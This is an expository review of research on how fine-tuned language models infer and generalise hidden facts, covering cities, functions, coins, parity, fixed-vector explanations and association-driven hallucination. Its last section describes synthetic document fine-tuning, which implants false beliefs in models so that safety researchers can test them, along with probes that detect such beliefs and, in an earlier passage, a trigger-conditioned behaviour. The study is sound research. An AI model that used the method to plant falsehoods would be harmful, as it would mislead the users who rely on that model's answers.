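Success also varied between functions that seem equally simple. The models gave the right definition of x − 1 about 65% of the time but showed no sign of being able to define x + 5. They often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead, so they had apparently learned that the function adds a small number. In a separate run GPT-3.5 could define x + 883, so models aren't limited to defining functions that are very common in ordinary text.

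A model can compute a function well and still describe it badly. In the online discussion of *Connecting the Dots*, one of the researchers reported a correlation of only about 0.16 between how well a model computed a function on inputs outside the trained range and how well it defined that function. One model computed 1.75x correctly for 82% of such inputs, yet its definitions included 1.5x, 3.5x and 15.72x. Its computed values matched the true function much better than they matched its own definitions. This is the opposite of the problem with O'Neill and colleagues' models, which could recite a fact without being able to use it.

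### Coins, parity and unnamed mixtures

The coin task required models to pool weak evidence, because a single flip reveals almost nothing about a coin's bias. To tell a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time, and be right nine times out of ten, an ideal observer needs roughly

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.28\,\big(\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3} + \sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2}\big)}{0.8 - 0.7}\right)^2 \approx 121$$

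flips. (The exact calculation in *Connecting the Dots* gives 122.) The models saw 1,500 examples per coin, so they had ample evidence.

The models only partly used what they had learned about the coins. When asked whether a coin's probability of heads was 0.7 or 0.8, every model preferred 0.8, whichever was true. But models trained on the 0.8 coins preferred it more strongly, and from the strength of this preference the experimenters could tell which coins a model had trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models. The weights therefore contained the information, but a user who asked the question would have received the same answer from every model. The models had also learned exaggerated biases, predicting heads more than 90% of the time for a coin that landed heads 80% of the time.

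In the parity task, each example revealed only whether the sum of several hidden values, each 0 or 1, was odd or even. If X1 + X2 + X3 is odd, four of the eight possible combinations remain, so a solver has to compare many such sums to find any one value. After training on 32,000 examples about eight variables, GPT-3.5 assigned an average probability of 80% to a variable's correct value, compared with 50% for guessing. It could also use the values, such as to decide which branch of a program would run. For some of these tests, the experimenters first had to put worked examples with other variables in the prompt, because training on answers of 0 and 1 had made the models unlikely to write anything else.

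The mixture task tested whether models need a name to attach what they learn to. Each training document showed three inputs and their outputs for one unnamed function, drawn at random from a hidden pair. The models then had to pick exactly the two functions in the pair from five candidates. They did poorly, though better than the baseline. The test prompts began with an imitation training document with the outputs blanked out. This improved the results, perhaps because the models had partly attached what they learned to the training format in place of a name.

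GPT-4 made better inferences than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks on which both were tested. On coins, parity and mixtures, it did so even though it was no better at the training task. Larger models may therefore be more likely to learn the hidden fact even when they do no better at the training task, but OpenAI's models differ in more than size, and the Llama 3 models showed no clear trend with size. The 8-billion-parameter version was better than the 70-billion-parameter version at stating the hidden values but worse at using them in programs.

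### The same examples in the prompt

Here models did better with information learned by fine-tuning than with the same information in the prompt, the reverse of most of the earlier comparisons. The experimenters put up to 200 relevant training examples in GPT-3.5's prompt and asked the same questions, without letting it write out any reasoning. It did no better than the baseline on locations, coins and parity. It beat the baseline on functions and mixtures, but was still worse overall than the fine-tuned models. Increasing the number of examples from 10 to 200 made little difference.

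The results may differ from the earlier experiments because a model can copy a celebrity's name from its prompt, but a prompt with 200 distances doesn't contain the word "Paris". The model would have to work out the city in the brief computation before its answer, whereas fine-tuning spreads that work over hundreds of small updates.

The comparison is uneven because fine-tuning used thousands of examples for each question, and the experimenters designed the tasks to show what fine-tuning could do. With distances in its prompt, GPT-4o did better than GPT-3.5 but still worse than a fine-tuned model. The weak results from prompting are useful mainly as evidence about when the inference happens. If GPT-3.5 can't work out the city from 200 distances in its prompt, it is unlikely to do so at test time by recalling distances from training. It more likely learned which city it was during fine-tuning.

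### The fixed-vector explanation

A model that has learned to predict distances from City 50337 might treat the code as another name for Paris. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels et al., 2025) presents evidence for something close to this in Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google.

They fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which adds $BAh$ to the output of a weight matrix when its input is $h$. This addition can in principle point in a different direction for every word the model reads. To see whether it did, Wang and colleagues trained an adapter on a single layer and recorded the addition at 20 positions in a training example and 20 in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all the additions lay along the same line:

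$$BAh_t \approx c_t\, v$$

Here $v$ is a fixed vector and $c_t$ is a number that can vary with the position $t$. The adapter had in effect learned to push the model's activations along a single direction, although it could have learned something more complex.

The researchers then dispensed with the adapter and trained a vector directly. For cities and functions, they added it only where the code name appeared:

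$$h_t \longrightarrow \begin{cases} h_t + v & \text{at the code name} \\ h_t & \text{everywhere else} \end{cases}$$

Although none of the model's original weights changed, the vector produced the same kind of inference as LoRA and did so at least as well.

Wang and colleagues propose that the model already represents the relevant concept, and that many of its existing circuits use this representation. Gemma can already estimate how far Tokyo is from Nairobi, identify Tokyo's country and name its food. Training on distances produces a vector that makes the code name work like "Tokyo" when the model estimates distances. The code name then also works in questions about country and food, because the circuits that answer them use the same representation. On this account, fine-tuning teaches the model which of its existing concepts the code name refers to, and almost nothing about Tokyo itself.

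A later reviewer of *Connecting the Dots* argued that training would find this solution because treating the code as a known city is simpler than storing hundreds of separate distances. The reviewer added that if the model represents cities in a suitably linear way, each training step can move the code's representation a little closer to that of the right city. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (2025) makes a related argument mathematically, tracing out-of-context inference in a simplified transformer to the kind of solution that gradient descent tends to reach when it trains a product of two matrices.

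The vector does not seem to be a simple "Tokyo" direction. The words closest to it were only unrelated fragments. The trained vectors had almost nothing in common with an obvious candidate for such a direction, the difference between the model's activations for the real concept and for the code name. Adding this difference in early layers also works well, and repeated training runs on the same function found vectors that differed from one another. Many different vectors can apparently trigger the right computations. The weak link between computing a function and defining it suggests that a code name can become connected to some of a concept's uses but not others.

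The inference also depended on how the researchers applied LoRA. With adapters on all layers, Gemma was almost unable to answer the new questions about cities and functions. With a single adapter at a well-chosen layer, it succeeded after training on the same data, probably because one adapter had less opportunity to overfit the examples. A vector of a few thousand numbers can't store many separate distances, so it almost has to capture what they have in common. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear which case GPT-3.5 resembles.

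Wang and colleagues tested only two of the five original tasks, cities and functions. Accuracy for Tokyo rose noticeably only in a narrow band of middle layers, while 3x + 2 worked well in the early layers. They also studied models trained to make risky or safe choices. For the safe version, the words closest to the vector included "cautious" and "lowering", which makes the interpretation more convincing there. They did not test coins, parity or mixtures of functions. A vector at the variable's name could plausibly represent a hidden 0 or 1, but a mixture has no name to attach a vector to.

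They did try a harder case. A model learned to take risks only when a trigger phrase was present, and then had to report that it had such a trigger. A fixed vector was enough to produce the conditional behavior, but neither LoRA nor the vector led to correct reports, so this case can't show whether a vector would be enough for the inference. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) later used the same approach to recover other fine-tuned behaviors with a single vector, which extends the explanation to more dispositions but not more facts.

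### Why the reversal curse does not block the inference

Identifying a city from distances and saying who directed "A Journey Through Time" make different demands on a model, which may help explain why it can do the first but not the second, even though the first seems harder. To answer the question about the film, the model has to produce a name that it never had to predict from a description in training. City 50337 is named in the question, as it was in every training prompt about it. Even when a training answer began with the code, as in a sentence saying that City 50337 is north of Kinshasa, the model could copy it from the question. The model also knew Paris before fine-tuning, whereas Berglund and colleagues' celebrities were new to it.

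Inverting a function may not be a true reversal, though it looks more like one because the model gets the output and has to supply the input. The function's name is still in the prompt, and if that name makes the model treat f as x − 1, finding n when n − 1 = −76 is ordinary algebra. *Connecting the Dots* gives much the same explanation and adds that simple functions aren't arbitrary, unlike the link between an invented person and a film.

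The closest test to the reversal curse would be to give the model the city and ask for its code name. The experiments included questions in this direction. In one, the model had to pick which of five code names stood for a place in France. In others, it had to identify the function name for x + 5, the coin to use to get heads, or the variable with the value 1. The models could often answer such questions, but every prompt listed the possible names, even in the parity task, where the model had to write out a name instead of choosing a letter.

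When the prompt shows the code names, a model can go from each name to the city it stands for. For example, it can identify City 93524 as São Paulo and City 50337 as Paris, then pick the one in France. Lin and colleagues' models seemed to do the same with invented celebrities when they could choose from a list. None of the tests included an open question such as "What is the company's code for Paris?"

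The fixed-vector account predicts that fine-tuning would not teach the model to produce a code name from the city alone. If the vector acts only where the code name appears, it has no effect on a prompt that mentions Paris but no code, so the model would be no more likely than before to begin its answer with the digits 50337. When the codes appear as options, the vectors act on them, and the model can compare what each one stands for. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 may change more than this, so the prediction could fail, but the results are compatible with a reversal curse for code names.

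The kind of training may also matter. Shi's models learned to write "Japan" but often couldn't use it in a second reasoning step. A model trained on distances isn't trained to write "Paris" but has to use the location to predict the numbers, so training directly rewards a representation that later steps can use. No experiment has isolated this difference. A useful test would compare models that learn a fact from a statement with models that learn the same fact from its consequences.

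All the tests of City 50337 also kept the system prompt from training, which described the GPS company and explained that the codes stood for real cities. The models therefore transferred what they had learned to very different questions, but only with a training cue that also told them what kind of thing to look for.

### Other directions of inference

Models can also infer several hidden numbers at once. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on example choices that gave particular weights to the options' attributes. When the models were asked how much weight they gave each attribute, their answers correlated moderately with the weights that explained their decisions (r = 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini). The weights came from fine-tuning, so the models could not have guessed them from general knowledge.

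*Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) tested abduction, which means reasoning from an observation to its best explanation, as when someone sees a wet lawn and concludes that it has rained. The model learned general descriptions and had to recognize which one fitted the examples in its prompt, whereas in the city task it learned from examples and had to state what they had in common.

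The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on questions and answers about three invented chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data described these habits but contained no examples of them. They then gave the model a conversation in which its own earlier replies followed one of these patterns, and asked the model its name and how it behaved.

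After one or more replies in German, GPT-4o gave its name as Pangolin at least 84% of the time. It did so 49% of the time with no earlier replies, so it already strongly favored that name, but the German replies raised the rate considerably. GPT-4o showed no comparable increase for the other two chatbots, and replies full of words beginning with vowels made it less likely to call itself Axolotl. GPT-4o mini failed with all three chatbots.

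The Pangolin result is relevant to the reversal curse because the prompt doesn't contain the name. The model has to get from German replies to "Pangolin", the reverse of a description such as "Pangolin replies in German". But the training data consisted of questions and answers, and if some of them asked which chatbot speaks German, the model had already been trained in the required direction. It is also unclear whether the model reasoned from the replies to a description and then to the name, or merely associated German with Pangolin. To test this, Imran and colleagues suggest asking which chatbot would *not* have written the replies, since a simple association would give the wrong answer.

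In a second experiment, they trained GPT-4o in seven rounds to use more and more words beginning with vowels. A model that had first learned the descriptions reached 50% after four rounds, while a model that had not learned them took all seven. If the first model learned faster because it had recognized itself as Axolotl, it should have used that name increasingly often. Its use of the name rose at first, but fell after the second round and ended below where it had started. The researchers point out that later training may have erased the name, so the evidence that the model learned faster is stronger than the evidence for why.

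The function task can also run in the opposite direction, from a definition to its outputs. In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) trained models on the source code of functions, then tested whether they could work out the results for particular inputs when the prompt named the function without showing its code. The models learned to do this only when they had also trained on both the code and worked examples of other functions, either before or after seeing the test functions' code.

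With such practice, Qwen3-14B learned roughly as much from one piece of code as from 100 input-output examples. Practice on some functions made others usable, much as practice with request forms made new capitals available in Jang and colleagues' experiment. The models ran the functions less reliably than when the code was in the prompt, and had only a limited ability to combine two functions they had learned separately.

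## Extending an arbitrary new relation to untrained cases

The models that identified City 50337 had trained on thousands of examples about that city. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) tested models on places that never appeared in the fine-tuning data. They taught models that Paris goes with "crab" and Tokyo with "zebra", then asked about Munich. Each city's word depended on its continent, which the training text never mentioned.

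### Random labels and held-out places

The experimenters started from a relation the model already knew, such as the one between places and continents, and gave each continent a randomly chosen animal. If $e(u)$ is the continent of place $u$ and $\pi$ is the random assignment of animals to continents, the new relation is

$$\text{label}(u) = \pi(e(u))$$

Munich should get "crab" because it is on the same continent as Paris. The answer can't be guessed from the labels themselves, since nothing about Europe suggests a crab.

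The training sentences described an invented novel in which every place has an animal emblem, so that the models would not learn false facts about the world. Each model trained on some of the places, with four wordings per fact, until it gave the right animal for all of them. The experimenters then asked about the held-out places in a fifth wording. An answer counted as correct if the right animal scored higher than the relation's other animals, so with five animals a guess would be right a fifth of the time.

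Logic alone doesn't settle the answer, because Paris and Tokyo also differ in language, population and first letter, and a novelist could assign emblems by any of these. With enough examples, the continent becomes the best simple explanation, but a model can find it only if it already groups places by continent. Mehri and Schütze call this kind of inference statistical generalization, as opposed to drawing conclusions that must be true if the premises are.

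### Reading the continent from a place name

They hypothesized that a model extends the new labels well if its representation of each place already encodes the continent in a simple form. They measured this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Before fine-tuning, they gave the model the prompt "Paris is located in" and recorded its activation at "Paris". Because the model processes text from left to right, this activation reflects only what the model associates with the name.

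They compressed each activation to a list of 16 numbers, $z$, and fitted a classifier of the form

$$p(\text{continent} \mid z) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wz + b)$$

Each continent's score is a weighted sum of the 16 numbers plus a constant, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The probe works only if flat boundaries can separate the continents. If European places were scattered among Asian ones, the probe would fail, even if the model could compute each place's continent in further steps.

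The experimenters tested the probe only on places they had not used to fit it, and subtracted from its score the score for always guessing the most common continent. This difference is the relation's linear readability, which the paper calls "Pre-linearity". They also measured recall, or how often the original model picked the right continent when asked directly.

### Seventy relations in eleven models

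Mehri and Schütze repeated the experiment with 70 relations, such as the city where a company has its headquarters or the region where a town lies, in eleven open models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. Within each model, they correlated both measures with accuracy on the held-out subjects across the 70 relations:

| Predictor of accuracy on held-out subjects | Correlation | After controlling for the other predictor |
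|---|---|---|
| Linear readability | 0.87 to 0.92 | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| Recall | 0.63 to 0.74 | 0.40 to 0.58 |

The correlation for linear readability was still 0.70 to 0.82 after the researchers controlled for recall, the number of labels to choose from, the number of training examples and how familiar the subjects were. Any of the last three might otherwise have explained why readable relations did better. The researchers estimated familiarity by counting how often the names appeared in one open collection of training text, which is only a rough guide to what each model had seen. The choice of labels made almost no difference. In the smallest model, the correlation stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 when words from 13 other categories replaced the animals.

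A strong correlation was to be expected because the probe and the fine-tuned model both receive labels for some subjects and have to extend them to others. If fine-tuning changes the representations of places only slightly, it amounts to fitting a new classifier much like the probe. But a model could also have used its ability to name continents and attached the animals to those names, in which case recall should have been the better predictor. The study doesn't show that readability causes generalization, since the researchers compared existing relations without making any of them more readable.

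The models' mistakes give more detailed evidence. If a fine-tuned model wrongly assigns "zebra" to Munich, and "zebra" stands for Asia, the researchers could check whether the probe or the original model also ranked Asia highly for Munich. They analyzed 37,571 such errors, dividing the credit when several explanations fitted. The probe's top three answers accounted for 21.5% of the errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers among subjects. The original model's top three accounted for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling. The fine-tuned models thus tended to make the same mistakes as the probe, although most errors had some other explanation or none.

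### Facts a model can state and facts it can build on

Mehri and Schütze call a fact *active* if it helps the model generalize beyond recalling the fact itself, and *inert* if the model can recall it but can't build on it in a given task. A fact that is inert for learning emblems might therefore still help with another kind of question. The distinction is a matter of degree, and the experiments measure it for whole relations, not single facts.

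O'Neill and colleagues' models failed to use a fact when answering a question, whereas when a fact is inert, the model fails to use what it knows when learning something new.

Whether a relation is linearly readable seems to depend largely on what the model retrieves from the subject's name alone. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reported that for many relations, a single linear map plus a constant closely approximates how the model computes the answer from the subject, but that for others, such as a company's chief executive, it does not. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) found that in one 7-billion-parameter model, a linear map for countries' capitals gave the model's own answer 87.5% of the time, while one for people's fathers did so 7.5% of the time.

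Rohweder and colleagues predicted much of this variation without any information about the relation. They estimated which words the model was likely to produce about each subject after "is known for" and checked how highly the correct answer ranked. Across 28 relations, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the success of the linear map. When the model wrote freely about a city, it mentioned the country 96% of the time, but when it wrote about a person, it mentioned the father only 11% of the time. The representation of a name apparently includes some attributes before the prompt mentions them, while others require a further lookup. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why the included attributes can be read linearly. In its one-layer model, the vector for a subject contains a linearly readable component for each relation's answer.

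The emblem experiment relied only on facts from the models' original training, so it doesn't show whether a fact learned by fine-tuning could become active in the same way. Allen-Zhu and Li's results suggest that this would depend on the training text, since a classifier could read a person's employer from their name only after the model had trained on varied biographies.

### True and false conclusions from the same association

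Extending an arbitrary label to a new case counts as success in the emblem experiment, but in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues treat very similar behavior as an error. Fine-tuning on new facts can make models infer true things they were never told, but it can also make them hallucinate, or state falsehoods as fact. The paper argues that both effects result from the model associating attributes that occur together.

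The experimenters divided 100 invented names into five groups of 20 and gave every group two attributes. In one version, everyone in a group lived in the same city and spoke the same language. The models learned the city for all 20 people but the language for only four. The experimenters tested whether a model would extend the language to the other 16. For example, a model that had learned only that Raul lives in Paris would have to infer that he speaks French.

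Other versions paired attributes with no causal connection: country of birth with programming language, profession with disliked color, and sport with kind of music. Another version paired each city with the wrong language, such as Paris with Mandarin. A model trained on facts about four people born in Brazil who all code in Julia may predict that a fifth person born there does too.

The researchers ranked ten candidates (the five values of each attribute) by the probability the model gave them, and recorded the average position of the answer that fitted the pattern, where 0 is best:

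| Model | City and language | City and wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and color | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

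A model that had learned only to answer with a language would guess among the five and average 2. By that standard, 17 of the 20 results for unrelated attributes show some association, but several are close to guessing. The researchers also tried six learning rates and reported the one that did best on the test, which makes the associations look stronger than they would under typical settings. In a larger test that used real people's names and paired places of birth with sports, the averages ranged from 0.68 to 3.30, compared with 4.5 for guessing among the ten sports.

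The models presumably already knew that people in Paris speak French, so their near-perfect results for real cities and languages don't show that they learned the link between city and language from the four examples. Feng and colleagues' model drew a similar inference about Tokyo from knowledge it already had. The results for unrelated attributes are better evidence that a few examples can create an association.

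"Hallucination" is a debatable word for these results. If the only four people from Brazil in a model's training data all code in Julia, guessing that a fifth does too is not absurd. Mehri and Schütze count the same kind of extension as correct because they define the rule that way, even though linking a continent to an animal is no less arbitrary than linking a country to a programming language. The training examples alone don't show whether a regularity is a rule or an accident, so a model has to rely on prior knowledge. The models did make the inference more readily when the link agreed with that knowledge.

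### One matrix or two factors

To explain how the association forms, Huang and colleagues studied a transformer with one layer. It receives a name $s$ and a relation $r$, such as "speaks", and gives every possible answer $a$ a score. If the model pays equal attention to the name and the relation, the score is

$$f(a \mid s, r) = W(a, s) + W(a, r)$$

Here $W(a,s)$ is the support that the name $s$ gives to the answer $a$, and $W(a,r)$ is the support from the relation $r$. The relation "speaks" can favor languages over cities, but a preference for French that is specific to Raul has to come from Raul's column of the matrix $W$.

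If the model stores $W$ as a single table of adjustable numbers, training on "Raul lives in Paris" raises the entry for Paris in Raul's column and lowers the entries for all the languages equally, so French gains no advantage over German. Huang and colleagues prove that, from a uniform starting point, such a model never does better than guessing among the languages, however long it trains.

An actual transformer computes this matrix as the product of two smaller steps, $W = W_O W_V^\top$. Each answer then has a vector $o_a$, each name has a vector $v_s$, and

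$$W(a,s) = o_a \cdot v_s$$

Training on people who live in Paris and speak French gives the vectors for "Paris" and "French" something in common. Later training that moves Raul's vector toward "Paris" therefore also moves it toward "French". In the experiments, both versions fitted the training data perfectly, but only the factored one predicted the missing attributes.

Any matrix that one version can represent, the other can too, so the difference lies in which solution training finds. When many matrices fit the data, gradient descent on the single table tends toward the one with the smallest Frobenius norm, whose square is the sum of the squared entries. With two factors, it tends toward the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, because

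$$\lVert W \rVert_* = \min_{W_O W_V^\top = W} \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert W_O \rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_V \rVert_F^2\right)$$

The nuclear norm is low when the columns repeat a few shared patterns. A small example shows the effect. Let the rows be Paris and French and the columns Alice and Raul. Training has set every entry to 1 except the one for Raul and French:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & x \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lVert M \rVert_F^2 = 3 + x^2, \qquad \lVert M \rVert_*^2 = 3 + x^2 + 2\,|x - 1|$$

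The Frobenius norm is smallest at $x = 0$, where Raul has no link to French, while the nuclear norm is smallest at $x = 1$, where Raul's column is a copy of Alice's.

The paper also gives a lower bound on how far the correct missing answer leads the alternatives in the factored solution. If $m_{\text{train}}$ people in each group have both attributes and $m_{\text{test}}$ have only one, and the trained answers lead by at least 1, the missing answer leads by at least

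$$\min\left\{\sqrt{m_{\text{train}}/m_{\text{test}}},\; 1\right\}$$

With four and 16 people, as in the experiments on large models, this is 0.5. The lead is positive with at least one complete example, which fits the finding that four were often enough. The mathematics doesn't depend on a causal link, so the model extends accidental pairings just as it extends real ones. However, the proof for the factored version assumes fixed attention and a single layer, and the theory doesn't cover knowledge from earlier training.

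Theorists often merge the two factors for convenience, as Zhu and colleagues did when analyzing the reversal curse. Keeping them separate would not by itself remove the curse, since full-size models also show it. Paris and French are linked through several people, so a shared pattern can extend the link to Raul, but the invented celebrities had no such connections.

In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) applied the same mathematics to two-step questions. Their small models learned facts leading from $a$ to $b$ and from $b$ to $c$ but could not get from $a$ to $c$. Adding training examples that mapped each $b$ to itself made accuracy almost perfect when each $a$ led to only one $b$, but accuracy fell steadily as the number of such links per item rose to nine. The one-layer model had associated $a$ directly with $c$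 instead of taking two steps, so the preference for shared patterns can produce answers that look like reasoning in simple cases without providing a general ability to reason.

### New facts that disturb old ones

Learning new facts can also damage a model's knowledge of unrelated facts when their representations overlap. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) taught models the countries of invented places. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The models learned both kinds perfectly. After a million facts about places with realistic names, accuracy on facts the model already knew had fallen 39 percentage points from its peak. With random identifiers, it never fell by more than 4 points.

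To vary the resemblance gradually, the researchers replaced parts of the realistic names with pieces of random identifiers. They measured how similar the original model's representations of the invented places were to those of real cities, then taught it 10,000 facts of each kind:

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Loss of accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
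| Two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of memory in which each place has a vector $k$. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece changes the score of "Greece" for Milan roughly in proportion to the overlap of the two vectors:

$$\text{change in score} \;\propto\; k_{\text{Bergadena}} \cdot k_{\text{Milan}}$$

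The same kind of overlap would help a model extend "crab" from Paris to Munich. In that case, the hidden rule groups the two cities together, whereas Bergadena's location has no bearing on Milan's.

Training on a single text can have a similar effect. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on 1,320 short texts, each in a separate run. After training on a passage that linked joy with the color vermilion, a model became more likely to give vermilion as the color of sand and polluted water. The effect was much weaker for questions about other subjects, such as countries or jobs. It was strongest when the original model had assigned the key word a low probability in the passage, and there was little spread when that probability was above about one in a thousand. One likely reason is that an expected word produces a small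 loss and therefore a small change to the weights. Models trained on documents about a false claim can likewise mention the claim where it is irrelevant.

A new fact can therefore spread too little and too far at the same time. A model that has learned that Bergadena is in Greece might be unable to name Bergadena when asked for a place in Greece, because of the reversal curse, and might also become less reliable about Milan. More training on the same sentence might not fix the first problem and could make the second worse.

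The unwanted spread is at least partly avoidable. In a test with real facts, Kaplan and colleagues penalized the model for moving its token probabilities away from those of an earlier copy. Accuracy on known facts then fell by 2 points instead of about 15, and the model learned the new facts almost as well as it did without the penalty.

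## False facts implanted through documents that carry a tag

Someone who deliberately teaches a model a false fact wants the model to use it wherever it is relevant and not bring it up elsewhere. Slocum and colleagues pursued both aims with synthetic document fine-tuning, which means training a model on many generated texts that all treat a chosen claim as true. Safety researchers want such a method partly to test how a model behaves when it has a false belief about its situation.

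### Forty thousand documents about cakes

To implant the false claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F rather than 350 °F, the process starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. A language model then lists kinds of document that might exist in that world, such as textbooks and news articles, generates ideas for specific documents of each kind, and writes and revises them. This produces 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and costs roughly $80 per claim.

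The experimenters mix these documents, each preceded by the short tag, with 40,000 untagged web texts. Since the tag doesn't count toward the loss, the model trains on

$$L = -\sum_{d}\sum_{t}\log P(d_t \mid \text{tag}, d_{<t}) \;-\; \sum_{w}\sum_{t}\log P(w_t \mid w_{<t})$$

where $d$ runs over the documents about cakes and $w$ over the web texts. Everything the model learns about 450 °F, it learns in text that follows the tag. If the fact were strictly tied to that context, a user who asked about cakes in an ordinary chat would still get the answer 350 °F.

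Slocum and colleagues mostly used Llama 3.3 70B and compared the method with prompting and direct weight editing. For prompting, they had another model write 20 persuasive system prompts and kept the one that worked best. For weight editing, they used AlphaEdit, which calculates a weight change that replaces one association with another, such as 350 °F with 450 °F. Since AlphaEdit handles one short statement at a time, they split each description of a false world into many such statements.

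### Using the claim and defending it

They tested 24 false claims at four levels of plausibility:

| Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Egregious | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the model's training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 |
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |

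The first group of tests measured generality, with tasks like the smart-oven code and the estimate of bakery maintenance costs. Both prompted and document-trained models usually acted on the false claims, except in practical tasks involving egregious claims. The trained models did so even though writing code is very unlike the articles they were trained on. They also gave the false answers as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English, the only language of the documents. AlphaEdit did poorly, often implanting one consequence of a claim without the rest.

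Prompting a model to believe a false fact stopped working when the experimenters challenged it. In one test, they told each model that its recent fine-tuning had included something false and told it to answer from common sense and first principles. A model trained to believe that Kansas voters had passed an anti-abortion amendment in 2022 still reported that it had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted model correctly answered that voters had rejected it. Trained models also held their position better over four turns of debate with another model. A prompted model can still use the true fact stored in its unchanged weights, whereas document training seems to have made that fact much harder to reach.

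Extra reasoning did not make false answers consistently rarer either. Slocum and colleagues had a trained Qwen3-32B reason for up to about 1,200 tokens and told it to look for contradictions. Within a single piece of reasoning, the model switched between the false claim and the true one at most 10% of the time. In one case it wrote that 350 °F was common advice but still chose 450 °F.

A simulated web search that returned the true account substantially reduced belief in the false claim. But a search result supporting the false claim increased the untrained model's belief by about as much, so the reduction probably reflects how readily models accept an authoritative source in the prompt.

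Training worked least well on claims that contradict basic knowledge. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that contained it. When models saw the full true and false accounts side by side, neither prompting nor document training made them reliably choose the egregious falsehoods. Across the 24 claims, the probability the original model gave to the false answer predicted how well training would work, explaining nearly 60% of the variation on most tests. Training on 40,000 documents can therefore produce either a firm or a fragile belief, depending on what the model already knew.

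### Probes for truth and falsehood

Slocum and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the model's activations to separate true from false statements about ordinary topics, then applied it to the implanted claims. After document training, it usually classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false, except for the most egregious claims. But it did much the same for prompted models, which stopped asserting the claims under pressure, so passing this test is weak evidence of lasting belief.

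In a stricter test, experimenters implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in one smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They trained classifiers on these and on 20 facts they had not implanted, leaving out one topic at a time for testing. This time the classifiers' training examples included implanted falsehoods, and the classifiers detected most of the falsehoods, but they missed all the false events dated after the model's training data and three of the five dated before.

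The classifier could have detected traces of the generated documents' style rather than the model's disbelief in a claim. Those documents contained many more words expressing surprise than web text does.

### Belief in the fact and mention of it

Slocum and colleagues added the tag and the web text because models trained on the documents alone brought up the false claim where it did not belong. One of their claims was that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had done very well in trials and won unanimous approval. A model trained on it might mention Relyvrio when a user asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy. The experimenters counted any mention of the subject, whether or not it agreed with the false claim, and measured belief separately with questions about the fact:

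| Training data | Mentions on loosely related questions | Belief when asked about the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | Far more than the original model | Strong |
| Documents and web text | Fewer | Little changed |
| Tagged documents and web text | Somewhat more than the original model | Little changed |

The models still gave the false answers in ordinary chat, even though none of the questions contained the tag. The fact therefore leaked almost completely, while the habit of mentioning it leaked much less. Removing the web text made unwanted mentions more common again, and including the tag in the loss weakened belief on some tests.

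Slocum and colleagues attribute the drop in mentions to what training rewards. Because so many documents open with the false claim, a general bias toward its subject makes the documents easier to predict. When a tag precedes every document, the model can confine this bias to tagged text, and training on the untagged web texts favors this.

The same reasoning suggests why the model also believed the false temperature when the tag was absent. Few ordinary web texts state the right temperature for baking a cake, so almost nothing in the training data rewarded the model for answering 350 °F without the tag. Mixing in untagged documents that give the true temperature would test this explanation.

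Another result supports the distinction between belief and mention. The experimenters told models that they had recently been fine-tuned on some information and asked them to guess what it was. Models trained without the tag sometimes named the right subject, about equally often whether the question asked for *true* or *false* information. The subject apparently came up because training had made it prominent, rather than because the model regarded it as true or false. Models trained with the tag could almost never identify it.

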